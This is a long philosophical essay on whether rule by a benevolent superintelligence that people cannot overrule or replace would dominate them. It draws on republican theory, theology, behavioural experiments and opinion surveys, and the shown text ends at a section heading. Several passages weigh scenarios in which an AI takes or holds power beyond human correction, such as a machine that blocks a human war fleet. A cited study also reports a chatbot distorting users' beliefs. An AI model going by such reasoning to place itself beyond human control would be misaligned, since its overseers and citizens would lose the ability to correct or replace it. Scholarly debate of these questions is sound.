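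Subsidiarity leaves a task with the local body if that body can do it well, even when someone else could do it better. Suppose a village runs its school well, and an AI could run it 10% better. The village keeps the school. A superintelligence could probably do almost everything better than a town council, but if it respected subsidiarity, it would still leave a great deal to people. For problems that no human institution can handle well, such as a fast-moving pandemic, the principle might even favour giving an AI some authority for a time.

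Leo also wants people to take a real part in decisions. His model is the biblical governor Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. Applied to AI, this means communities should be able to make choices and correct them, not merely supervise a system after someone else has set its standards. He recalls that an earlier pope valued democracy because citizens can choose their leaders and replace them peacefully. A republican would agree with all this, although Leo's reasons concern human dignity and growth more than protection from a master.

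Leo's encyclical calls for AI to be "disarmed". By this he means taking it out of the military and commercial race for ever more powerful systems, freeing it from monopoly control and opening it to public debate. He also means rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. That assumption is close to Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, and Leo's rejection of it applies directly to a superintelligence. He wants to stop AI from dominating humanity, but he is not asking people to give it up.

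Both documents warn mainly about the people who control AI, and say little about AI controlling people. The Vatican worries that a few powerful companies could manipulate consciences and democratic politics, and calls misuse by malicious individuals a more pressing concern than AI's theoretical risks. It also notes that humanity is ceding control of resources to machines, and that human control over systems that learn for themselves may weaken. Leo XIV writes that big technology companies, rather than states, now hold the highest level of power in the digital world. He warns of elites who would treat others as second-class humans. He has doubts about "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values, for the same reason, arguing that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral.

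Neither document discusses a benevolent AI that no human controls. Leo denies that AI systems have a conscience or understand what they produce, which may be why he looks for the master among their owners. His principles of subsidiarity and participation still cover the test case, because its citizens cannot correct or replace the system, whether or not a company is behind it. His complaint about private monopolies would not apply, because there would be no monopolist.

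A Protestant statement comes closer to the trustee argument. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published an evangelical statement of principles on AI. Its signatories deny that any technology should usurp the dominion and stewardship that God has entrusted to humans alone. They welcome AI as an aid to human decisions, but deny that people can or should cede their moral responsibility to any present or future AI, because God will judge only humans for what they and their tools do. Their position therefore applies even to a superintelligence that behaves well.

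### If the machine is the better steward

Building AI may itself be a proper use of dominion. The Vatican regards technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation, and Pope Leo writes that innovation can be a way of sharing in the divine act of creation. A farmer who installs an automatic sluice gate is still looking after her land, and a government that lets an AI manage the country's reservoirs could say that it is still looking after them.

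The trustee argument can accept this, because it objects only to a transfer that people cannot reverse. If the farmer can open the gate by hand, she is still in charge of the water. The case is harder if human control itself does the damage. Suppose an AI sets fishing limits that would let the cod recover in ten years, but voters who can overrule it raise the limits before every election, and the cod disappear. If the purpose of stewardship is to care for creation, a people that gives up its power to overrule the AI seems to be the better steward.

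In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the theologian Marius Dorobantu (2022) takes seriously the possibility that an AI could rule the earth better than humans do. He points out that humans have caused enormous suffering through industrial farming and are heating the atmosphere, so an AI would not have to meet a high standard to do better. He also expects people to hand over power willingly, because the systems will be competent and convenient. This possibility threatens the royal reading of the image of God, which holds that humans are God's image because they rule the earth for him. On that reading, a machine that ruled it better might be a better image.

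Dorobantu answers that humanity's task is not only to govern. He draws on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who thought humans have a priestly calling to raise the world towards God through a relationship of love. Dorobantu also finds the image of God in human relationships, which depend on people being vulnerable and needing one another. An AI with backup copies on several computers does not need anyone in that way. He therefore advises theologians to put less weight on worldly government, where AI may outmatch us, and more on the spiritual side of dominion.

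This protects the belief that humans are special, but it weakens the case against AI rule. A priest can pray, and friends can love one another, under a government they do not control. If prayer and love are what make humans the image of God, the citizens in the test case may have lost nothing essential. Leo XIV also explains the image mainly in terms of relationship, and holds that a person's dignity does not depend on ability or position. On that view, AI rule cannot take away anyone's dignity, though it could still fail to respect it.

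A better reply keeps the royal reading. An office belongs to the person appointed to it, so an ambassador keeps her post even if a more gifted diplomat joins the embassy. If God appointed humans, an AI that governs better than they do is at most a talented deputy. The same holds for the fishing limits. A court can remove a trustee who has mismanaged a fund, but the trustee may not choose a permanent successor on her own authority. She should manage the fund better or get help that she can dismiss.

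This reply fits well with a passage in the Quran where God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth, a word that many Muslims understand as a deputy or vicegerent. The angels object that humans will cause corruption and shed blood, while they praise God. God answers that he knows what they do not. In another passage, he offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, and humans accept it although they are unjust and ignorant. Commentators disagree about what the trust consists of, and some take *khalifa* to mean only a successor. But on the common reading, God gives humans the position knowing that the angels behave better.

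A story in the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, goes further. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure. A tree moves and a stream runs backwards to prove him right, and finally a voice from heaven announces that the law is as he says. Rabbi Joshua replies, quoting Deuteronomy, that the law "is not in heaven". God has already given it to humans, who decide by majority. God is later reported to have laughed and said that his children had defeated him.

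The voice is correct, so the rabbis cannot be rejecting it because it might be wrong. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that always gave the correct legal answer could advise a court but not overrule one. The story is limited as a model for politics because the majority is a small body of scholars, not the whole people, and its authority comes from a law that God gave. The decision also does harm in the story, where the rabbis go on to ban Eliezer, who was right, and part of the world's harvest fails.

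### Readers who do not believe

All these arguments start from premises that an atheist rejects. If nobody entrusted the earth to humans, they are accountable to no one for it, and Locke's argument that people cannot sell themselves loses its first premise.

Some of the reasoning still holds if someone other than God is the giver. Locke argued that a legislature may not transfer the power to make laws, because it holds that power from the people. A parliament that let authority drift to an AI system would break this rule whether or not anyone believed in God. The argument does not cover a handover by the people themselves, since they are the ones who gave the power. A secular thinker could reply that each generation holds self-government in trust for the next. But the next generation would then be the beneficiaries, and if they preferred AI rule, it would be hard to insist that their parents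 had wronged them. The religious version avoids this problem because the children's preferences do not determine what God wanted.

Unbelievers may also doubt that the belief that God made every human being in his image has done much to protect people from masters. Leo XIV admits that popes once regulated and legitimised forms of slavery, and that the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was wholly incompatible with human dignity. He asks for pardon in the Church's name. Christians held this belief throughout that time, so it does not lead automatically to the conclusion that nobody should have a master.

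Believers and unbelievers can still support the same laws for different reasons. A rule that humans must always be able to overrule and replace an AI system would satisfy both a republican and a Southern Baptist. They would disagree about a country where everyone wanted to give up that power. The Baptist would think its people were breaking a duty to God, but she would need a further reason to stop them by force. They could reply that their duties to God are not hers to enforce. Her best reason would be that their children will have no say in the decision, which an atheist could also accept.

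## If rule by a superior AI is domination, is rule by God?

A believer who objects to AI rule because nobody could overrule the AI has to explain why God's rule is different, since nobody can overrule God either. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children, destroy his wealth and cover him in sores to test his faith. Job complains that he can't get a fair hearing, because God is both his accuser and his judge, and no third party could restrain God. Toni Alimi's *Divine Domination* (2025) turns this complaint into a general problem for belief in an all-powerful God. A human slave could at least run away or revolt, but nobody can escape a ruler who is everywhere or overthrow one who cannot lose.

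### Luck's substitution

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, tests Sparrow's case against friendly AI by applying it to God. Luck reads Sparrow as concluding that people who want to be free should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it would dominate them. If God would dominate people too, anyone who accepts the argument should want God not to exist.

Philosophers call this attitude anti-theism. It concerns what people should hope for, so a believer can be an anti-theist, and an atheist can wish there were a God.

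Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and does not rely on any particular scripture. Such a being would know the best thing to do, and no irrational impulse would stop him from doing it, so he would also be perfectly good. The argument works even if God never intervenes in the world, as long as he could.

A believer might resist this conclusion by arguing, for example, that God's goodness sets him apart from the machine. He would interfere with people only for good reasons, and he would understand their interests better than they do. But if Sparrow is right that good intentions don't stop a machine from being a dictator, they don't stop God either.

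God might also consult people before acting, for instance before flooding the world. Some traditions add that free will already gives people some control. Luck answers that free will is necessary for the kind of control Pettit means, but not sufficient. A slave, for example, has free will but lacks that control. Sparrow also thinks that people must be able to overthrow a ruler who stops listening, which they could not do if the ruler were God.

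A perfectly good God has a fixed character, because he cannot want to do anything immoral. Few theologians doubt that such a God is an agent, so Luck sees no reason to share Sparrow's doubt that a machine with fixed desires would be one.

Sparrow's remaining reason is Pettit's eyeball test. Sparrow thinks people could not look a superintelligence in the eye as equals, and they are even less equal to God. Luck concludes that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God as well as to the machine.

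### Two futures

Luck himself responds by denying that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against human interests. Despite its efforts, the technologies it helps create make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one, and end up destroying or dominating all other sentient life.

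The second future is the same until the attack, but this superintelligence can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the plan. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though humans have a master in it. He infers that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for an agent that would interfere only when it was right to. That agent would tolerate much bad behaviour, such as a parent scolding a child slightly too harshly, but it would stop a parent who burned a child with a cigarette.

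The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* similarly argues that machines that behave better than people might take away our freedom to favour our own tribes, and that losing the freedom to behave badly is not always a loss.

The second future is plainly better, but a republican can explain why without giving up her ideal. In the first future, humans become the masters of everyone they don't kill, so there is far more domination than in the second. Someone who wants as little domination as possible should prefer that humans lose some of their freedom and the aliens keep theirs. The example sets one group's freedom against another's, so it doesn't show that freedom matters less than Sparrow thinks.

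It also concerns people who are about to commit an atrocity. A police officer who tackles a gunman does not wrong him, but that gives the officer no right to run the town. The AI in the test case also has power over newborn babies and people who would have voted against any attack. Luck could reply that nobody knows in advance who will plan an atrocity, so the power to stop one must already exist. That is a good argument for a standing power to stop massacres, but not for a power to set aside an election about schools. However, a machine strong enough to disable a war fleet might be strong enough to do anything else it liked.

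Luck compares only two machines, and a third that refused to help design the weapons might do better than either. A gunsmith who won't sell to a murderer doesn't dominate him. Similarly, a machine that withheld its help would not be interfering with people, as long as they kept the options they had without it. Refusing would fail if humans could already win the war by themselves.

Luck also imagines an alien civilisation that could interfere with humans whenever it liked but is so wise and kind that it would do so only when that was right. He rightly finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. But a slave can want to be free of her master without wishing that he had never been born. Similarly, people could be glad that the aliens exist and still prefer them not to have power over Earth. It is harder to separate God's existence from his power, because most believers think he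 could not exist without it.

### Parents

Luck finds more support for optimal freedom in child-rearing. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that parents dominate their children and that some of this domination is justified. Small children cannot authorise or control what adults do to them, so she uses the version of republicanism on which power is dominating unless it is forced to serve the interests of the people subject to it. Parental power fails this test because, in many places, parents can refuse a vaccine for their child, dismiss a nanny she loves, or move her away from all her friends. The state could prevent every abuse only by watching families constantly, which would destroy the intimacy children need.

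Luck takes this to show that people should object only when someone dominates them wrongly. But Gheaus thinks republicans must find even justified parental domination "prima facie objectionable", meaning that there is a real objection to it but other considerations outweigh that objection. On her view, it would be better if children could have the same care and intimacy without being dominated.

She also wants to reduce it as far as possible. Parents could shut other carers out of a child's life only for the child's sake. Day care would be compulsory from an early age, and every child would have a secular version of godparents to turn to if things went badly at home. Each carer would have less power because none could exclude the others at will. Rule by a single superintelligence would be close to the opposite of this arrangement if people had nobody else to turn to.

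Luck says he isn't comparing adults to children, and uses parents only to show that domination can be permissible. The example does show that. But a parent's power is justified by needs that the child cannot meet herself and will mostly outgrow, and the power in the second future is justified because it protects third parties from an attack. Neither reason justifies permanent rule over competent adults who threaten nobody.

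Domination can also wrong someone even when it is the best option available. Alimi imagines a slaveholder in the American South who finds an abandoned black child in the woods. He takes her home as his slave and treats her as gently as he can, because every other master would be crueller and slave-catchers might seize her if he freed her. She could not reasonably hope for a better life, but her slavery is still unjust. If that is right, people may still have a complaint against a good superintelligence even if they should prefer it to the alternatives.

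Luck accepts that people would lose some freedom under such a machine, and he isn't confident that a real one would be the right kind of agent to have power over them. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call the analogy with God highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. The second point is easy to see, since not knowing how a machine works is a poor reason to trust it as believers trust God.

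### God is not a rival

Believers may reply that Luck has the wrong idea of God. The Dominican theologian Herbert McCabe, in *God* (1980), follows Thomas Aquinas in denying that God is one more individual in the universe. Suppose Fred eats his left sock. To find out whether he did it freely, we would look for drugs, hypnosis or a brain infection. We wouldn't look for God, because being free means being independent of other creatures, and nobody could exist independently of the creator. McCabe thinks God causes Fred's free actions by making him the person who performs them. A slavemaster has to be another inhabitant of the universe, so on this view God can't literally be one.

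Hewitt (2024) applies this to politics in *Liberating God*. If one person is wholly responsible for freeing some slaves, nobody else can be responsible for it in the same way. But Moses and God can both free the Israelites, because God acts through what Moses freely does and does not compete with him.

If this reply works, it clearly distinguishes God from AI. A superintelligence would be an inhabitant of the universe, running on chips and electricity, and when it blocked a citizen's plan, its will would prevail over hers. The reply also doesn't depend on God being wiser or kinder than the AI, which is an advantage because the AI may be very wise and kind.

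Hewitt accepts that this God has no emotions, does not respond to creatures and is very unlike a person in the usual sense. Many believers, however, pray to a God who listens, gets angry and changes his plans. If God is an agent of that kind, as Swinburne thinks, Luck's comparison still applies. Even if God is not a rival power, that might be little comfort to Job, who was ruined by God's power.

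McCabe accepts much of Friedrich Nietzsche's objection, which he presents as the claim that even a kindly slavemaster is a slavemaster. He agrees that a creator and a mere creature could not love each other as equals. He answers with the Christian belief that God raises people to share in his own life and so gives them real equality with him. This is closer to what a republican wants than any amount of kindness would be, because it ends the inequality. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that made people as capable as itself would have a much better defence against the charge of domination than one that merely looked after them.

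### God could not do wrong

Many believers hold that God is necessarily good and so could not turn cruel under any circumstances. An AI's goodness would depend on its engineers having made no mistakes and on nobody altering it later, so rule by AI would be riskier than rule by such a God. Such a God also seems to meet Sparrow's demand for a ruler that *could not* act against people's interests.

But a good ruler might sometimes have to act against the interests of the people it rules, as Luck's superintelligence does when it saves the aliens. Alimi points out that believers often explain suffering by saying that God permits it for the sake of a greater good, or for reasons that humans cannot know. Either explanation allows God to set back one person's interests for the sake of something else. A necessarily good God would then never interfere wrongly, but people would still have no control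 over when he interferes. He would therefore dominate them on Pettit's later theory, which requires that they have such control, but not on a theory that counts power as arbitrary only when it may fail to serve the good.

Another puzzle is whether someone who cannot do wrong deserves credit for doing right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Divine Freedom*, many philosophers think that God's perfect goodness includes moral perfection, which requires moral responsibility. If responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, it is hard to see how God could be both morally perfect and incapable of wrongdoing.

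### God leaves people to govern

On another view, God rules so lightly that people govern themselves. Hewitt quotes McCabe's remark that belief in one creator, rather than in many meddling gods, "leaves history in human hands under the judgement of God". People who no longer blame the gods for their misery can look for its human causes.

This is a weak reply to republicans, because the AI in the test case also leaves people to hold their elections and is still their master. It also fits badly with the claim that God is not a rival, since McCabe denies that God makes people free by withdrawing from them, as a master does when he frees his slaves.

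To avoid dominating people, God would have to give up some power or give them the means to block him. Alimi thinks this might be a solution, but that believers would need to explain who holds the blocking power and how it works. The Talmud's story of the rabbis who overrule a voice from heaven comes close to describing such a power, though it concerns only the law, and God could presumably have insisted. God's promise in Genesis never to send another flood limits what he will do, but nobody could enforce it.

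### Accepting the conclusion

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin accepted that rule by God is domination. In *God and the State*, he wrote that "God being master, man is the slave", and thought that God could serve human liberty only by ceasing to exist. More recently, Thomas Nagel has said he hopes there is no God. Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, explains how someone could reasonably share this hope without denying that God is good. Luck (2012), in *Should We Want God Not to Exist?*, also defended Nagel's hope, though in 2024 he offered believers a way to resist it.

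A common objection is that a good God would permit a loss only if it were necessary for some greater good, so his existence could not make things worse overall. Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, replies that this objection rests on an ambiguity. One reason to agree with Kahane is that God's goodness governs what God permits, and God presumably did not choose to exist. Penner, in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, considers whether someone should prefer that God not exist if his existence would rule out goods that seem to make her life meaningful. Independence might be one such good. Penner develops the argument for this preference but ultimately rejects it.

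Ballard (2024) argues in *The Threat of Anti-Theism* that believers would find it hard to agree that God dominates them, regret it, and go on believing. If God's existence is bad for us, Ballard argues, the theism of most practising believers is false.

Other believers gladly accept God as their master. The names Abdullah and Obadiah, for example, both mean "slave" or "servant" of God. But this attitude can have political effects if people who admire God's unchecked power come to expect the same on earth. *Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025) finds disagreement about this among Reformed theologians, whose tradition goes back to Calvin and others. Some of them have been eager to remove domination from their account of God's rule.

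### Using both arguments

A preacher who says that nobody should live at another's mercy, but that everyone lives at God's, has to explain why God's rule is different. Her explanation should rest on something no AI could have, such as being the creator of everything, or owning people as Locke thought God does. She shouldn't appeal to God's wisdom or kindness, because a superintelligence might have enough of both to claim the same exemption.

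Her principle would then be that no *creature* should be anyone's master. Kolodny's ideal, which Pettit quotes as "having no other individual as master", is similar but concerns only human masters, while hers would also rule out machines. Her principle also fits the trustee argument, which already assumes that God may hold people to account whether or not they agreed to it. But an atheist has no reason to accept the exception for God, so the preacher and the atheist would object to AI rule on different principles. If she borrows the atheist's principle, that all uncontrolled power makes people unfree, she will have to apply it to God.

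Neither has to give up Sparrow's practical advice, because people decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists. Even a believer who concedes that God dominates her can object to acquiring a second master, especially one that other people are building.

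## How much should this wrong count against gains in welfare?

Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Identifying those circumstances requires a way to weigh the wrong of domination against the cures, wealth and safety that AI rule could bring.

Suppose a society's welfare, in arbitrary units, is 100 under human rule and would be 130 under AI rule. These figures leave out the wrong of domination. The simplest way to include it is to subtract points from the score for AI rule. AI rule then scores higher than human rule if the wrong counts for less than 30 points, and lower if it counts for more. For example, subtracting 20 leaves 110, and subtracting 40 leaves 90.

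Someone could instead treat domination as a constraint. People may not put others under a master just to make anyone better off, but they may do it to avert a catastrophe. This constraint forbids AI rule in the example, however heavily domination counts against welfare, unless human rule is heading for catastrophe. An absolute bar forbids AI rule whatever the alternative is. If human rule would lead to a nuclear war that left welfare at 5, and AI rule would prevent the war, the constraint would allow AI rule but the absolute bar would not.

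| Rule | Human rule 100, AI rule 130 | Human rule 5, AI rule 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 20 | AI rule | AI rule |
| Cost of 40 | Human rule | AI rule |
| Constraint, except to avert catastrophe | Human rule | AI rule |
| Absolute bar | Human rule | Human rule |

### A cost, a constraint or a bar

The absolute bar on AI rule is hard to accept when the alternative is nuclear war. Many people would die, and the survivors would probably be at the mercy of whoever still had weapons, so refusing AI rule might not protect them from domination. Republicans don't need the bar, because they can follow Pettit, who in *Republicanism* treats non-domination as a goal for the state to promote and so can accept some domination if it prevents more. The trustee argument gives a believer better grounds for the bar, because the benefits of breaking a duty to God do not cancel the duty. But even she might think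 God would agree to a transfer that saved the people he had appointed.

Treating the wrong as a constraint, rather than as a loss to be weighed against gains, explains why some acts are wrong even when they produce a larger gain. Mr. Jacque said it was not a question of money, and Steenberg Homes would have wronged him even if crossing his field had saved the company a million dollars. A surgeon may not take a kidney from a healthy man without asking, even if the patient who receives it gains more than the man loses. If putting people under a master is a wrong of this kind, a gain of 30 does not justify it.

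But a constraint may also require choosing a number. Robert Nozick, who defended constraints on how people may treat one another in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), left open whether they may be broken to prevent a moral catastrophe. If they may, someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose it is welfare below 20. A society that would have welfare of 21 under human rule must then keep human rule, even though AI rule would raise its welfare to 130, while a society that would have 19 may hand over power. Defenders can avoid this jump by letting the constraint weaken gradually as the outlook gets worse, but it then looks more like a wrong that counts very heavily against gains in welfare and can be outweighed by them.

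Uncertainty adds to the difficulty. Suppose there is one chance in ten that human rule ends in the nuclear war. The expected welfare of human rule is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5, so AI rule is better on the cost rule if domination counts for less than 39.5. Under the constraint, someone must first decide whether one chance in ten is enough to trigger the exception. Anyone who wanted AI rule for other reasons would be tempted to exaggerate that chance.

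The exception is also narrower than it seems. As with Luck's machine that stops the attack on the aliens, a threat of war would not justify wider powers or powers that outlast the threat.

Human rule and AI rule are rarely the only options. Suppose people kept a very capable AI system as an adviser and could overrule it when they liked. Because they would sometimes reject good advice, their welfare would be 120, compared with 130 under AI rule. Even if the wrong of AI rule counts for only 20, AI rule scores 110 and the adviser is the better option. Much of the benefit that people expect from AI, such as new medicines, might be available this way, so the size of the wrong matters less than the example first suggests.

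### Looking for a number

Whoever decides how much weight to give domination has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If welfare includes autonomy, as some theories hold, the figure of 130 may already reflect part of what people lose by having a master. That weight should then reflect only the rest of the loss.

Pettit's account of degrees of domination helps rank forms of AI rule. An AI system that controls only air traffic has power over few of people's choices, so it should count less against gains in welfare than one that commands the security forces, and a ten-year arrangement should count less than a permanent one. But the ranking doesn't show whether the worst form should get a weight of 20 or 40.

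Judgments about other cases can narrow the range. Suppose that the just French annexation of Libya in Stilz's example would also make every Libyan 30% better off. Someone who still objects should be slow to accept AI rule for the same gain. If she would accept the annexation to save Libya from a famine, that shows roughly where her limit lies. But someone else may set the limit elsewhere, and neither has an obvious way to prove the other wrong.

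Economists have a more direct method, which is to find out how much people will pay to stay in control.

### What people give up for control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied pairs in which one person, the principal, could keep a decision that affected both of them or delegate it to the other. To measure the value of the decision right itself, they compared the principals' choices with the values the same people put on lotteries with equivalent payoffs. They concluded that people value decision rights beyond the outcomes they bring, and found that this extra value was higher when more was at stake and when the two people's interests were closer. The effect of closer interests is surprising, because delegation should be least worrying when the other person wants much the same thing.

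In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked them how likely each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but the participants did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence could also explain why people bet on themselves. In the abstract of an earlier version, the researchers attribute part of the gap between participants and payoff-maximisers with accurate beliefs to overconfidence, but find that 34% of it can be explained only by a taste for control.

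Neither experiment shows why people value control. They may enjoy choosing, enjoy having power over someone else, or dislike being subject to someone else's choice. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, tried to separate these motives with 244 students at the University of Cologne. In each round, one player in a pair bid for the right to pick one of two cards. Typically, one card would give him 75 points and the other 25. If he won, he saw which card was better for him and picked it. If he lost, his partner picked a card to suit herself, without knowing which one he preferred, so he had an even chance of either result.

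Winning was therefore worth 25 points to someone indifferent to risk, the difference between a certain 75 and an average of 50. Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated each player's dislike of risk from a separate set of lottery choices. Players bid about 10 points more than this dislike could explain, or about 20% of the 50 points at stake.

In another version of the game, a player who won received the only card in the box, which always paid him the higher amount. Winning protected him from his partner's choice but gave him no choice of his own and no power over her. Players overbid by about as much as before. Depending on the version and the statistical method, a dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of players, and there was only weak evidence that they wanted freedom of choice or power. Only 22 of the players in this analysis played the version in which winners had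 no choice, so the result needs support from larger studies.

The result still helps republicans, who object to dependence on another's will rather than to a shortage of options. But the partner in the game makes decisions for her own benefit, whereas the AI in the test case never interferes. An experiment closer to the test case would give the partner a veto that she was certain not to use, then measure how much people would pay to remove it.

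Players might also mind a machine less than a person. Neri and Rommeswinkel describe an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser in which people wanted better odds before trusting another person than before trusting a random device. Jeffrey Butler and Joshua Miller found that people wanted the most compensation when the other person could act with full intention. Citizens may therefore demand little compensation for living under an AI ruler if they regard it as a device, but more if they regard it as an agent, which the test case gives them good reason to do.

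Suppose the percentages from the laboratory applied to government. Taking 15% off the 130 points available under AI rule leaves 110.5, which is still more than the 100 under human rule. People would have to be willing to give up about 23% before they preferred human rule. The figure from the card game supports human rule even less, because 20% of the 30 points at stake is only 6.

These sums are too crude to justify AI rule. A student who loses control of a card game gets another chance in the next round and leaves with the same rights as before. People may well pay a small share of their earnings to control a quiz bet and a much larger share to keep control of their government. The experiments do establish that many people value control for more than its results, so anyone who calculates the benefits of AI rule from income and health alone omits something those people value.

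### What people want from AI

Surveys give more direct evidence about government, though their results depend a good deal on the question. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that in a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, 37% of people thought an AI could make better decisions for them than their political representatives. Only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the actual choice. Many people seem to accept that AI might decide better but still not want it to decide.

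Americans draw a similar line, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a report on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Some 72% had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI, without human supervision, make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would accept help from AI. For example, 34% would let it assist with hiring decisions if it did not have the final say.

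Other polls find much more support. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans and over 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a poll, sponsored by the Heartland Institute, in which 41% of likely American voters under 40 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy, while 49% were opposed. Respondents may be thinking mainly about how much they dislike their politicians, and if AI replaced only some politicians, the rest might still be able to overrule it.

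The refusals are ambiguous too. A person may reject AI decisions on parole because she thinks the AI will make mistakes. In a YouGov poll, 73% of Americans said they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. To find out how many object to AI rule itself, a pollster would have to describe a system that everyone knows to be safe and fair, and ask whether people should still be able to overrule it.

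How people use AI makes this comparison harder still. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her values with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs by confirming a delusion, for example, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in one of these ways.

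Some users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Others asked it what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its words unchanged. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got approving ratings more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, although it could also be a short-term preference that people would later regret.

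The study shows how unreliable approval can be. Ratings were above average where there were signs that users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average where users had shown signs of acting against their values, often by expressing regret. It seems people disapproved mainly when they had noticed that something was wrong. These findings aren't evidence of domination, because a user can normally close the conversation, and a citizen of the test case could hold accurate beliefs and act on her own values every day while still living under a master.

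Preferences can't settle how much domination matters. A slave who has come to like his master might pay nothing to be free, but republicans hold that liking his master makes him no freer. An AI system that advises people all day could also shape what they think of being ruled by it. The amounts people would pay or accept also depend on their wealth. If a poor family would give up its vote for £500 and a rich one would want £50,000, it doesn't follow that domination wrongs the rich family a hundred times as much.

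Strong preferences can be just as misleading. Slave owners valued their control over other people enough to fight for it, but that gave them no claim to keep it. Preferences still matter in other ways, because they affect how well people's lives go, at least on some theories of welfare, and because someone who freely accepts a master has a weaker complaint than someone who refuses. But the compensation a person would accept is still not the measure of what others owe her.

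### Whose complaint, and how many times?

Each person who lives under the AI has her own complaint, so it may seem natural to add the complaints together. In the earlier example, a democracy's mistakes kill 1,000 people a year, all of whom AI rule would save. Suppose the democracy has 50 million citizens and each victim loses 40 years of life. The yearly loss is then 40,000 years, or about 350 million hours, which is about seven hours per citizen. If a year of domination is worse for each citizen than losing seven hours of life, the total favours keeping the democracy, even though the deaths would continue.

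Many people will find that conclusion repugnant. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up. On this view, a man who will die 40 years early has a much stronger complaint than a citizen who will live comfortably under a master, however many such citizens there are. This comparison favours AI rule, unless domination is a wrong serious enough to belong in the same class as an early death. Most people would probably say that about slavery, but far fewer about the test case.

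The complaint about collective self-government may not grow with population. Iceland has fewer than half a million people and India has over a billion, but it would be odd to say that annexing India would wrong the Indian people thousands of times as much as annexing Iceland would wrong the Icelandic people. Under the cost rule, the collective complaint could be a fixed amount for each people.

People can also include the complaint in the expected-value calculations they use to think about AI risk, which multiply how bad an outcome would be by its probability. Suppose welfare would be 100 under human rule and 130 under AI rule, but there is a probability *p* that the AI turns out badly and welfare falls to zero, although people survive. If they ignore domination, AI rule is better as long as 130 × (1 − *p*) is more than 100, so they could accept a risk of up to 23%. If they subtract 20 for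 domination whether or not the AI behaves well, 130 × (1 − *p*) has to exceed 120, and the most they could accept is just under 8%.

Safety research reduces *p*, but it doesn't reduce the penalty for domination unless it also gives people control over the machine. If engineers cut the risk from 8% to zero without giving people that control, the penalty of 20 would remain, and this is the main thing the complaint adds to a calculation about risk.

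Some arguments for taking AI risk seriously depend on future people. Suppose ten trillion people could live in the centuries ahead if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten million lives on average, more than many large health programmes could save. Critics doubt that such tiny probabilities should guide policy, or that anyone has a duty to bring future people into existence.

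Neither doubt applies to the domination complaint. A woman of 30 who would spend the next 50 years under an AI she cannot check has the complaint herself, even if no more children are born. The eight billion living people whom extinction would kill also have a complaint of their own against it, but hers would remain even if the danger of extinction had passed.

Large future populations could also count against her. If AI rule made trillions of happy lives possible, it might produce the highest total welfare even after subtracting 40 for everyone who lived under it, since each life would still score 90. People alive now are protected from being outweighed by possible people only if her complaint works as a constraint or the calculation gives less weight to lives that might never begin.

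Those future people could complain too, even if they had good lives and would never have existed without AI rule. Many children born into slavery would never have existed without it, and they plainly had a complaint against their masters. Those born under AI rule wouldn't need to show that they would have been better off never being born, because a person can be wronged without being made worse off.

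### People who already have masters

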